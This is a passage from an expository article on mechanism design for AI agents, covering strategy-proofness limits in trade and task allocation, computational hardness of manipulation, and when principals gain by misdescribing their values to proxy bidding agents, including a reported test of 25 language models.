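A fixed price avoids the subsidy. If the protocol sets a price of 1/2, the agents trade when the client's cost is above 1/2 and the contractor's is below it, which happens a quarter of the time. The client's cost then averages 3/4 and the contractor's 1/4, so the average gain per task is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Neither side can move the price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But the protocol misses every useful trade in which both costs are on the same side of 1/2, such as when the client's is 0.45 and the contractor's is 0.05.

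*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) cites a proof by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson that strategy-proof trade with a balanced budget is essentially limited to fixed prices. Kang and Vondrák show that if the buyer's and seller's valuations come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the distribution's mean. That price always captures at least half of the available gain, and the guarantee improves as more buyers and sellers join the market.

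Dropping strategy-proofness gains little here. The best mechanism in Myerson and Satterthwaite's sense trades only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The agents can reach this result by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the client's offer is at least as high as the contractor's ask. In equilibrium, the contractor asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the client offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.5, the contractor asks for 0.45 and the client offers about 0.42, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

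| Rule | Agents trade when | Average gain | Strategy-proof | Average outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays c, contractor receives v | v is above c | 1/6 | Yes | Subsidy of 1/6 |
| Split the difference | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | No | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 1/8 | Yes | None |
| Profit-maximising broker | v exceeds c by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | Yes | Broker keeps 1/24 |

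Splitting the difference captures about 84 per cent of the available gain and the fixed price 75 per cent. The extra nine points depend on both sides having correct beliefs about each other, which is a lot to ask of agents that have just met. A broker who controls the only channel between them captures just half, because it has to restrict trade to make a profit. (The last row also assumes that the broker reports each side's number honestly to the other, which it may have no reason to do.)

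The theorem doesn't apply when the agents already know that trade is worthwhile. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) states it for cases where the gains from trade are uncertain. If every client's cost is above 0.6 and every contractor's is below it, a price of 0.6 is efficient. A fixed price can also be efficient when there are gaps in the possible costs. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller values the item at 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at 0 or 3, so a price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. A platform that handles standard jobs may be close to such a case, while one that handles unusual jobs probably isn't.

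### Equal chances for equal agents

Without money, agents can't show how strongly they prefer a task by paying for it. Lotteries could still take account of how strong their preferences are, because an agent might accept a smaller chance of its favourite task in return for a smaller chance of its worst. Suppose three agents must each do one task, and each task would take them the following number of minutes.

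| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 60 |

All three agents rank the tasks in the same order, so random serial dictatorship gives each agent a one-in-three chance of each task. A and B each expect to work for 40 minutes, and C expects to work for 28.3. All three would prefer that C take task 2 and that A and B toss a coin for the other two tasks, because A and B would then each expect to work for 35 minutes and C would work for 15.

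A protocol could find this lottery by asking agents for their times, minimising the total and breaking ties with a coin toss. But A could then claim that task 3 would take it 70 minutes. The protocol would give A task 1 for certain, and A's time would fall from an average of 35 minutes to 10.

The economist Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that with three or more agents and an equal number of tasks, no protocol can be strategy-proof, efficient before the random draw and symmetric, meaning that agents with identical preferences expect to do equally well. The theorem allows agents' preferences to differ in strength as well as order. Two agents can meet all three conditions by tossing a coin whenever they want the same task.

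Designers usually settle for random serial dictatorship, which is efficient after the order is drawn but not before. Using a fixed order would be efficient in both senses, but it would not be symmetric.

### When each agent takes several tasks

Top trading cycles works because each agent wants only one item. If agents take several, strategy-proofness again leads to dictatorship. With two agents, this follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each must take two of four tasks. An agent gets a different pair in each of the six possible splits, so it need not be indifferent between any two of them. If agents may rank the six pairs in any order, choosing a split is equivalent to voting among six outcomes with unrestricted preferences. Any strategy-proof rule that can produce every split must therefore let one agent choose its favourite pair and leave the rest to the other.

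In 2001, Szilvia Pápai extended this result to any number of agents, with the added condition that the rule is *non-bossy*, meaning that an agent can't change what others receive without changing what it receives itself. A rule that is strategy-proof and non-bossy, and that can produce every possible allocation, must be a *sequential dictatorship*. One agent takes its favourite bundle, then another takes its favourite from what is left, and so on. The designer can choose only the order, which may depend on earlier choices.

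Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus reached a similar conclusion in 2003 for efficient rules under which no group of agents can gain by misreporting together. If the rule must also ensure that extra items never hurt anyone, the order in which agents choose has to be fixed in advance.

These results explain why it was so hard to repair the protocol in which agents take turns picking one task at a time. Allowing fewer allocations helps. For example, the designer could package the four tasks into two fixed pairs and toss a coin if both agents want the same pair. This is strategy-proof and treats the agents alike, but it may separate tasks that one agent would do well together. The menus with fixed exchange rates avoid the impossibility in the same way, because the organisation rules out many trades from the start. Dominant resource fairness avoids it by assuming that agents need resources in fixed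 proportions, which limits how they can rank bundles.

### Equal workloads over time

The foster care agencies in Highsmith's study insist on equal workloads, which rules out dictatorship. They must also assign each case as it arrives, so exact balance conflicts with efficiency even when workers report truthfully. Suppose two workers must each take one of the next two tasks. Worker A likes type X best and worker B likes type Y best, but the first task to arrive is of type Z, which both rank second. If A takes it and an X arrives next, B has to take the X, and the two would rather swap. If B takes it and a Y arrives next, A has to take the Y, and again they would rather swap.

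Long-run balance is a weaker requirement, but it still can't be combined with efficiency and strategy-proofness. Suppose tasks of types X and Y are equally common. An X is worth 3 to worker A and 2 to worker B, while a Y is worth 1 to each. If B held many X tasks and A held many Y tasks, B could swap two X tasks for five Y tasks, and both would gain. So an efficient rule must give nearly all the X tasks to A. Balance then gives B nearly all the Y tasks, worth 1 each.

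If B claims an X is worth 4 to it, then by the same reasoning B gets nearly all the X tasks. Each is really worth 2 to B, so the lie doubles B's payoff. The average value per task across both workers falls from 2 to 1.5. Without the balance requirement, a protocol could reward B for honesty by changing the number of tasks it gets, but the requirement fixes B's share.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. Choosing one worker to do everything is efficient and strategy-proof, but not balanced. Giving each new task to whoever has had the least work so far is balanced and, like the agencies' rotation, strategy-proof. Highsmith's play-money market, the *Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism*, gives up strict strategy-proofness instead. Workers report at the start how much they value each type of task. Software then finds the prices and budgets that make expected workloads equal, and buys chances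 of receiving tasks on each worker's behalf. As each task arrives, a lottery assigns it according to those chances.

Workloads can still become unequal temporarily. A typical US caseworker handles nearly 14 cases a quarter, and under this mechanism the expected gap from an equal share would be at most 3.7 cases.

The incentive to lie can depend on the size of the workforce. In simulations, Highsmith calculated an upper limit on what workers could gain by lying, as a share of the gap between their best and worst balanced allocations. When every task counted equally and the number of task types grew more slowly than the workforce, the average limit fell from about 21 per cent with four workers to 5 per cent with 60. When some tasks counted as more work than others, it could exceed 50 per cent and didn't shrink as the workforce grew. A small team of specialised agents whose jobs vary greatly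 in length would therefore have little protection against exaggeration.

### Which properties can be combined

| Setting | Desired properties | Can one protocol have them all? |
|---|---|---|
| One joint decision among three or more outcomes, with any ranking possible | Strategy-proof, every outcome possible, no dictator | No, but majority voting works for two outcomes |
| An outside buyer pays for tasks | Strategy-proof, efficient, individually rational | Yes, with VCG payments, if the buyer can cover the bill |
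| An outside buyer has a deadline | Strategy-proof, smallest makespan | No, if payments depend only on reports and agents' times are unrestricted |
| Agents pay only one another | Strategy-proof, efficient, balanced budget | Not in general |
| One agent outsources a task to another, and the gain is uncertain | Efficient, individually rational, no subsidy | No, even if honesty is only an equilibrium; a fixed price gives up efficiency |
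| One task each, no money | Strategy-proof, efficient, individually rational | Yes, with top trading cycles |
| One task each by lottery, three or more agents | Strategy-proof, efficient before the draw, symmetric | No; random serial dictatorship is efficient only after the draw |
| Several tasks each, no money, with any ranking of bundles possible | Strategy-proof, non-bossy, every allocation possible | Only with a sequential dictatorship |
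| Tasks arriving over time, no money | Strategy-proof, efficient, balanced in the long run | No, but any two are possible |

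## Protocols that rely on lies being hard to compute

When no strategy-proof protocol is suitable, a designer can still try to keep agents from finding useful lies. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this for voting in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). They looked for a rule whose winner is quick to compute but under which finding a useful lie would take an impractical amount of computing. They compared the idea to cryptography, where the intended reader can easily decode a message but an eavesdropper can't.

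Finding a profitable lie is usually considered impractical if the problem is NP-hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

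### A voting rule that hides its lies

Under many common voting rules, a useful lie is easy to compute. Suppose an agent knows how everyone else will vote and wants option X to win. It can put X first on its ballot, then fill each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without overtaking X. If at some place no remaining option qualifies, no ballot could have made X win. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this method works for plurality voting, for the Borda count (which awards points by place in each ranking) and for several other rules.

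An agent can't work out a false ballot by filling the places one at a time when the voting rule is based on one that chess federations use to break ties. The rule compares the options in pairs, and an option scores a point for each other option that it beats. If several options tie for first place, the winner is the one that beat options with the highest total score. Moving an option up the ballot can therefore help any rival that has beaten it.

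Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a useful lie is NP-hard here by turning a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard into an election. The puzzle has on/off switches and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three named switch settings.

- Each switch becomes two options, "on" and "off". The other agents' votes leave these two tied with each other, so the lying agent's ballot decides which one wins.
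- Each condition becomes a rival to X that has beaten the three options it names. The rival is three points behind X on the tie-break and catches up only if all three of those options win their remaining contests.
- A setting counts as chosen if its option loses. X therefore wins exactly when every condition has at least one chosen setting.

An agent that could always find a winning ballot quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

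This proof uses elections with many options. A puzzle with 30 switches and 40 conditions becomes an election with 1,302 options, most of which are there only to adjust the scores. Even then, a computer could try all of the puzzle's switch settings, about a billion. When there are only a few options, as in the vote on three data centres, an agent can try every possible ranking.

### Finding the best lie when agents pick in turn

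When agents take turns to pick tasks, an agent can gain by leaving an easy task until later if nobody else wants it. With two agents, the best lie of this kind is easy to compute. *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for an agent that knows the other's ranking. If the agent can get a given set of tasks at all, it can do so by picking them in the other agent's order of preference, so each set is quick to test. The agent goes down its own ranking from the top and adds each task to its set if it can still get the whole set.

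In the earlier four-task example, the method finds the strategy that helped A, which is to aim for P and Q and take Q first because B ranks P last.

The method can fail with three agents. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 pick one item each in turn, and agent 1 then gets the last one. Agents 1 and 3 both rank the items a, b, c, d, while agent 2 ranks them c, d, a, b. If agent 1 is honest, it gets a and d. If it takes c first, agent 2 takes d, agent 3 takes a, and agent 1 gets c and b. When the items are worth 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 to agent 1, the lie raises its total from 4.1 to 5. The method misses this lie because it keeps a, can't add b or c, and so returns a and d.

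Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang claimed in 2014 that a fast method of this kind always finds the best lie. Both helped write the 2016 paper, which corrects the claim and proves that the problem is NP-hard when the number of agents can grow without limit. The proof again uses a logic puzzle. The lying agent's early picks set the switches, and the agent gets certain valuable items at the end only if the settings satisfy every condition.

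The problem is no longer NP-hard in this sense when the number of agents is fixed. *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Xiao and Ling, 2019) gives a method for n agents and m items whose running time grows no faster than (1 + m)ⁿ⁺⁴. Each extra agent raises the exponent, so the method soon becomes slow.

An agent that picks only a few items can simply test every set it might end up with. If 20 agents share 100 items and each gets five, there are about 75 million such sets, which a computer can manage because each test is quick. Hardness therefore offers real protection only when there are many agents and the liar picks many items.

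Xiao and Ling also proved that an honest agent always gets at least half the value it could get from its best lie. This limits what agents can gain by lying about items they want, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to tasks they would rather avoid. Suppose agent 1 would need one, two and 100 minutes for three tasks, and it picks first and last. Agent 2 picks second, and likes the two-minute task best and the one-minute task least. If agent 1 is honest, it takes the one-minute task, agent 2 takes the two-minute task, and agent 1 works for 101 minutes in total. If agent 1 takes the two-minute task first, agent 2 takes the 100-minute task, and agent 1 works for only three minutes.

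All these methods assume that the liar knows everyone else's ranking. Bartholdi and colleagues made the same assumption because a protocol that is safe against a fully informed liar is also safe against one who knows less. In practice, not knowing what others will report may deter an agent more than the difficulty of computing a lie.

### How often a random lie succeeds

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, it rules out a fast method that always finds the best lie, but not one that usually does. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that good shortcuts would make their idea less useful in practice. They also pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has a similar weakness, since it proves that a useful lie exists in some situation, but not how common such situations are.

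Later theorems estimate how common profitable lies are. Suppose every agent's true ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely, and one randomly chosen agent then changes its ranking at random. Let ε be, roughly, the share of possible combinations of reports for which the outcome would have to change to make the voting rule strategy-proof.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, found a lower limit, for three options, on the chance that the random lie helps the agent. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to four or more options in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), for rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. In the table, n is the number of agents, k is the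 number of options, and C and C′ are constants.

| Source | Number of options | Must the rule treat options alike? | A random lie succeeds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | No | Cε⁶/n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Yes | C′ε²/n |
| *The Geometry of Manipulation* | 4 or more | Yes | ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | No | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸k¹⁶⁷) |

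We learn little about computational hardness from the result for three options, because an agent can easily try all six rankings. The last two rows matter more because their limits shrink only as a fixed power of the number of options, while the number of possible rankings grows factorially. The lies are also simple, since the agent only shuffles four neighbouring options in its true ranking. It can look for a useful lie by trying random shuffles and running the rule on each, without understanding how the rule works. Mossel and Rácz conclude that computational hardness can't completely hide useful lies.

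However, the guaranteed probabilities are extremely small. With ten agents, four options and ε = 0.1, the third row gives about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ and the fourth about 3 × 10⁻²²⁵. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to improve them, so the true probabilities may be far higher. But a designer can't infer from the theorems alone that a particular rule is easy to exploit.

Defenders of the hardness approach also reply that real preferences are rarely spread evenly over all rankings. Friedgut and colleagues add that only a few agents might have successful lies available, while most have none they could find efficiently. Under plurality voting with n agents, for example, the share of situations in which a given agent can gain by lying falls at least as fast as 1/√n. The theorems also cover a single joint decision in which any ranking is possible, so they don't generally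 apply when each agent cares only about its own tasks.

Experiments give designers little reason to rely on lies being hard to compute. *Where are the hard manipulation problems?* (2010) describes growing concern that NP-hardness may not reflect how hard it is to find useful lies in practice. Its experiments suggest that these problems behave differently from other NP-hard problems, such as the logic puzzles used in the proofs.

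### When the protocol can't find the cheapest allocation

Limits on computing affect the protocol as well as the agents. VCG payments are strategy-proof only if the software finds the cheapest allocation, and for many kinds of task this is NP-hard. Designers may therefore have to use a shortcut that can miss the cheapest allocation. Nisan and Ronen (2011) studied the effects of such shortcuts in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*.

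The earlier VCG example shows the problem. A's costs for tasks 1 and 2 are 4 and 9, B's are 6 and 5, and C's are 8 and 7. B can also do both tasks together for 8, so the cheapest allocation gives both to B. Suppose the software instead gives each task to the agent with the lowest reported cost for that task alone, then applies the VCG payment formula to the result. If everyone is honest, A gets task 1 and B gets task 2, for a total cost of 9. B can change this allocation by reporting a cost of 3 for task 1, but whether B gains from the lie depends on C.

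| C's cost for task 2 | B's report for task 1 | Task 1 goes to | Task 2 goes to | B's profit | Real total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 (true) | A | B | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | B | B | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 (true) | A | C | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | B | C | −2 | 9 |

B has no dominant strategy, because its best report depends on what C reports. A also has a reason to lie. When C's cost for task 2 is 7 and everyone is honest, A receives 3 for work that costs it 4. It would avoid this loss by claiming a cost of 7 for task 1. The shortcut therefore removes both strategy-proofness and individual rationality.

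An agent's profit is still a fixed amount minus the total cost, where the total is the agent's own true cost plus the others' reported costs. So a lie helps the agent only if it leads the software to an allocation with a lower total. B's lie lowers the real total cost from 9 to 8 in the table's second row, but raises it from 7 to 9 in the last row.

A cleverer shortcut wouldn't solve the problem. Nisan and Ronen proved that, for a broad class of task allocation problems with no upper limit on costs, any shortcut that VCG payments make strategy-proof either always finds the cheapest allocation or can produce one arbitrarily far from the cheapest.

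The proof starts from a case in which the shortcut misses the cheapest allocation. The next step raises one agent's costs for the tasks it doesn't do in that allocation. If the shortcut then found the cheapest allocation, the agent could have gained by exaggerating its original costs, as A could above. A strategy-proof shortcut must therefore still miss the cheapest allocation. Repeating this step for each agent makes every other allocation as expensive as you like without changing the cost of the cheapest one.

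A shortcut does remain strategy-proof if the software considers only a fixed list of allocations, such as those that give all the work to one agent, and always finds the cheapest on the list. In the example, this would give both tasks to B. But suppose each agent could do one task for 1 and the other for 1,000, and different agents were good at different tasks. The work would then cost 1,001 instead of 2.

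### Letting agents improve the allocation

Nisan and Ronen's alternative is the *second-chance mechanism*, which lets agents help the software without lying.

1. The operator publishes the allocation software and a time limit.
2. Each agent reports its costs. It can also submit an *appeal*, a small program that reads everyone's reports and suggests an altered set of reports for the software to try.
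3. The mechanism runs the software on the actual reports and on each altered set. It keeps whichever allocation has the lowest total cost according to the actual reports.
4. It pays the agents by the VCG formula.

In the example, B can get the benefit of lying without the risk by reporting its true cost of 6 and submitting an appeal to have the software try 3 as well. When C's cost for task 2 is 7, the appeal produces the cheaper allocation, and B makes a profit of 3. When C's cost is 3, the appeal produces an allocation with a true cost of 9, so the mechanism keeps the original one, which costs 7, and B avoids the loss that lying would have caused.

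If everyone reports honestly, the result is never worse than what the software would have found alone. Nisan and Ronen also designed a version in which honest agents never lose money. The operator has to run programs written by agents it may not trust, but the time limit keeps the total computing time under control.

The mechanism isn't strategy-proof in the usual sense. Nisan and Ronen call an action *feasibly dominant* if the agent knows of no situation where another action would serve it better. They give the example of two people who submit chess programs to play each other. Neither can compute the perfect program, but one of them may know of no opponent against which a different program would do better than the one they submitted.

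Nisan and Ronen proved that an agent has an honest, feasibly dominant action if every lie it knows of works by exploiting the allocation software and the time limit is long enough to test those lies. The agent can then submit each lie as an appeal instead of telling it. This result may not hold if the agent knows enough about other agents' appeals, which are programs, to manipulate them with a false report. Nisan and Ronen thought such knowledge unlikely but left the question open.

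### When a protocol that allows lies does better

The revelation principle relies on a mechanism that works out each agent's best strategy and plays it for the agent. In *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) pointed out that a real agent may be unable to work out that strategy, and that a truthful mechanism then helps the agent in a way that leaves the designer worse off.

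Some protocols let an agent gain by lying but require it to solve a very hard problem to find the right lie. The designer does as well as under the best truthful protocol if the agent succeeds, and strictly better if it fails. Such a protocol can also move an NP-hard calculation from the designer to the agent.

For example, suppose an organisation lends out large and small machines for free. Some agents need a large machine, while the others would prefer one but could manage with a small one. A truthful protocol has to treat both groups alike, because otherwise every agent would claim to need a large machine. Suppose the organisation therefore gives everyone a large machine.

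The organisation could instead give a large machine only to agents that submit a sample workload with certain features. Agents that need a large machine already have such a workload, while the others would have to construct a fake. If they all succeed, everyone gets a large machine, as before. If some of them find this too hard, the organisation gives out fewer large machines. But agents may waste computing time trying to construct fakes, which they would have no reason to do under a truthful protocol.

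Honest reporting can also be hard to compute. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) shows that when computation reduces an agent's utility, the revelation principle can fail because sending a complete type takes too much computation. For instance, an agent that would have to price every combination of tasks under VCG might be better off with a protocol that requires it to report less, even if that protocol leaves some room for lies.

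### Agents that can write code and run solvers

Bartholdi and colleagues had human voters in mind. A software agent that knows a protocol's rules can simulate it and try thousands of reports before sending one. It can also pass the problem to a solver, a program that often finds good answers to large NP-hard problems even though they are hard in the worst case. Once someone writes a program that finds useful lies, other agents can copy it.

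As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which AI agents used code or solvers to search for profitable misreports. The closest evidence comes from *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), in which language-model agents ranked the partners they wanted to be matched with. In the cases where researchers examined misreporting, the agents knew one another's preferences and how many places were available.

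Under the *Boston mechanism*, which fills as many first choices as possible before considering second choices, agents that misreported got partners they preferred, at others' expense. A useful lie is fairly easy to find under this rule, because an agent that ranks a popular partner first and doesn't get it may find its second choice already taken. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often left agents worse off, even when a useful lie should have existed. The experiment couldn't separate agents that misunderstood the rules from those that overthought their strategy.

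So complexity did offer some protection against these agents, but we can infer little from the test about agents that can simulate a rule instead of reasoning about it in words. In such a small market, a program could try every possible ranking. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), language models wrote allocation rules as code, then evaluated and improved them over repeated rounds, with a separate step to keep them strategy-proof. They rediscovered several rules that economists had designed by hand. An agent could use a similar loop to improve its own false reports.

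More computing power can undermine voting rules that rely on lies being hard to compute, because a better solver helps an agent find lies that benefit it at others' expense. In the second-chance mechanism, a better solver instead helps the agent write appeals that lower the total cost, and the agent can profit from them while reporting honestly.

Designers can use the same tools to search for profitable lies before they release a protocol. Agents may also find any lie that this search finds, and a later model or a better solver may find one that it missed. A proof of strategy-proofness, by contrast, holds however much computing power the agents have.

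## When the agent reports on behalf of someone else

Strategy-proofness applies only to the report the protocol receives, so a principal may still gain by lying to its proxy. In July 2026, Dube worked out exactly when a principal should be honest with its proxy.

In this section, a *description* is what the principal tells its proxy, and a *report* is what the proxy sends to the protocol. Most of the research concerns auctions in which proxies bid to buy something, such as advertising space. The highest bid wins, and a principal's type is how much the item is worth to that principal.

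### The gain from misdescribing yourself

Treat the proxy as a fixed rule π that turns a description t into a report π(t). Its *reach* is the set of all reports that some description would produce. Let U(m | θ) be the expected payoff of a principal with true type θ when its proxy reports m and the other principals are honest with their own proxies. The proxy's *within-range regret* is

W(θ) = max U(m | θ) over all m in its reach − U(π(θ) | θ).

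This is the gap between the best the principal could steer the proxy to do and what the proxy does when the principal is honest. The most that the principal can gain by misdescribing itself is

G(θ) = max U(π(t) | θ) over all descriptions t − U(π(θ) | θ).

Dube's identity is that G(θ) = W(θ). As t runs through all possible descriptions, π(t) runs through every report in the proxy's reach and no others. Both formulas therefore take the maximum over the same payoffs and subtract the same honest payoff. So honesty is the principal's best choice exactly when W(θ) = 0.

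The identity distinguishes a proxy's ordinary regret from its within-range regret. Ordinary regret compares the proxy's report with the best one the protocol would accept, including reports the proxy would never send. Within-range regret excludes those reports, and it is the only part that gives the principal a reason to lie. A proxy that ignores its principal and always bids 10 is useless, but it has no within-range regret because lying to it changes nothing. In 60,000 randomly generated games, Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret 58 per cent of the time.

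Suppose a proxy bids the value it is told. The item is worth 200 to the principal, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300.

| Auction | Expected profit if honest | Best description | Expected profit from it | Within-range regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | 66.7 | 200 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Winner pays its own bid | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

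As in the one-task auction, a principal does best by reporting honestly in the second-price auction, where another bid sets the price, but not in the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. An honest principal with value v earns nothing in the first-price auction, so its within-range regret is the maximum of (v − b)F(b), where F(b) is the chance that a bid of b wins. In this example, a proxy that halved the stated value before bidding would remove the principal's incentive to understate its value.

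### Proxies that learn

The ranking of the two auctions reverses when proxies learn from experience. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied pairs of proxies that meet in the same auction many thousands of times. Each proxy shifts towards bids that would have earned more in earlier rounds, and never bids above the value it was told.

Suppose two principals in a repeated second-price auction tell their proxies that they value the item at 1 and 0.5. The first proxy soon learns to bid above 0.5, which always wins. The second then loses every round whatever it bids, so it never learns to prefer 0.5 to lower bids. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and in simulations the winner pays about 0.27 on average.

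A principal with a true value of 0.4 can exploit this by claiming a value of 1. Its proxy then wins almost every round at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per round. If the principal were honest, its proxy would lose to the one that was told 0.5.

In the first-price auction, both proxies end up bidding close to the lower of the two principals' values. The principal with the higher value wins and pays roughly what the item is worth to the other, as would happen in a second-price auction with honest bidders. The principals therefore have no reason to lie to their proxies. The proof covers two bidders and a broad class of learning methods, and it assumes that the pattern of bids eventually settles down.

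| How the proxy works | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bids the value it is told | Understating pays | Honesty is best |
| Learns over many rounds | Honesty is best | Exaggerating can pay |

A person can gain by lying to their learning proxy because the lie also changes what the rival's proxy learns. A calculation that holds the rival's bids fixed misses this effect. Dube's identity still applies if we treat the whole series of auctions as the protocol and the choice of a learning program with a particular value as the report.

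The companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), gives an example with production costs. Two firms each have a unit cost of 1/2, and their proxies repeatedly choose how much to produce. If both firms are honest, each earns 1/36. If only one firm lies, telling its proxy that its cost is 3/8, its proxy produces more, the other proxy learns to produce less, and the liar's profit rises to 1/32. But when both firms choose their best lies, each earns only 1/50.

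Learning proxies can also hurt the seller, who received 0.27 instead of 0.5 in the auction above. According to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the seller's revenue can fall to zero if the agents can pay one another outside the auction.

### Telling a proxy your budget

Advertisers often give an automated bidder a budget or a target cost per sale instead of a value for each item. The bidder then tries to win as much value as possible within that constraint. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) proved that advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting these constraints in both first-price and second-price auctions.

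In their example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete in second-price auctions for four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each proxy picks one multiplier and bids that multiple of every item's value. If advertiser 1 truthfully reports its budget of 20, the proxies can settle on multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins items 1 and 2 for 19.11, and neither proxy can afford to raise its bids enough to win another item.

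If advertiser 1 claims a budget of 10, the proxies can settle on multipliers of 1 for advertiser 1 and about 0.22 for advertiser 2. Advertiser 1 then wins the first three items for 10. It bids more than before, so items 3 and 4 together would cost advertiser 2 50, which is more than it can afford. Advertiser 2 bids less than before, which makes the first three items cheap.

This second outcome is also stable when advertiser 1 reports its true budget, so whether the lie helps depends on where the proxies would have settled had it been honest. Alimohammadi and colleagues require the worst outcome of honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider this too strict. They compare the worst outcome of honesty with the worst outcome of a lie, and likewise for the best outcomes.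 They prove that by either comparison an advertiser with a target cost gains nothing by understating it in a second-price auction, but their proofs don't cover budgets.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that advertisers do best by reporting honestly in first-price auctions if every proxy has to use a single multiplier. But using a single multiplier is a poor way to bid there, so advertisers might look for ways around it, such as splitting one campaign into several with different constraints.

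### Limits on what a proxy may bid

A firm or platform may want to cap a proxy's bids. Dube proved that if the principal has a single best bid within the proxy's reach, no cap can do all of the following:

- change the honest action, so that an honest description no longer produces the best bid;
- keep honesty optimal;
- leave the best bid reachable through some description.

To see why, suppose the best bid is still reachable under the cap. It was better than every other bid the proxy could originally reach, so it is also better than every other bid that remains. If honesty is optimal, an honest description must produce that bid, so the cap hasn't changed the honest action.

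In the earlier first-price auction, the principal's value is 200 and the proxy bids half of the value it is told. Without a cap, the proxy makes the best bid, 100, when the principal reports honestly.

| Cap | Bid if honest | Expected profit if honest | Best description | Expected profit from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.3 | 200 | 33.3 |
| 40 per cent of the stated value | 80 | 32.0 | 250 | 33.3 |
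| Soft cap: any amount above 40 shrinks to 40 per cent of itself | 64 | 29.0 | 380 | 33.3 |
| Hard cap of 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 200 | 21.3 |

A principal that knows about the first two caps can undo them. It can't undo the hard cap, so honesty stays optimal under it, but the principal loses its best bid.

In a second-price auction where proxies bid what they are told, a cap may not change the outcome if every principal can still reach their best bid. Dube shows that once all the principals inflate their descriptions to compensate, the winners and prices are the same as without the cap. If only some principals know how to do this, the cap puts the honest ones at a disadvantage.

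Hard caps can still make sense despite the theorem. A lost bid counts as a cost there because the theorem covers only the principal's expected profit from the auction. A firm that worries about a malfunctioning proxy may be willing to give up some of that profit to limit the damage.

### A test on 25 models

In July 2026, Dube tested the effect of a cap on 25 production models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The instructions told the model to maximise the client's expected profit. Dube asked each model for a bid at 25 stated values, from 50 to 650, then applied the soft cap from the table to its bids. The models didn't know about the cap.

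For each of five true values from 100 to 300, Dube compared the profit from an honest description with the highest profit from any of the 25 descriptions. The gap, or within-range regret, was positive for every model, with model averages from 2.2 to 5.8. The best possible bids would have earned 37.5 on average.

Seventeen models bid half the stated value, up to a maximum of 300. Each had a regret of 5.79, and their clients would have done best by stating 1.76 times their true values, on average. The incentive to exaggerate grew with the item's true value. An honest client gave up 0.12 at a true value of 100 and 14.40 at 300.

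Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest regret, at 2.2. Dube attributes small models' low regret to imprecise bidding, so it isn't a sign that they served their clients better.

In a second-price version with five of the models, all five bid the value they were told. Honesty would have been optimal without the cap, so any reason to lie came from the cap. The best descriptions inflated the client's value by a factor of 1.54 on average, and regret averaged 5.44. There was nothing to gain from lying only when the true value was 300, because the proxy already bid the most the cap allowed.

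Dube also rescored the original bids under a hard cap of 40. Regret fell to zero for all 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 compared with their best bids.

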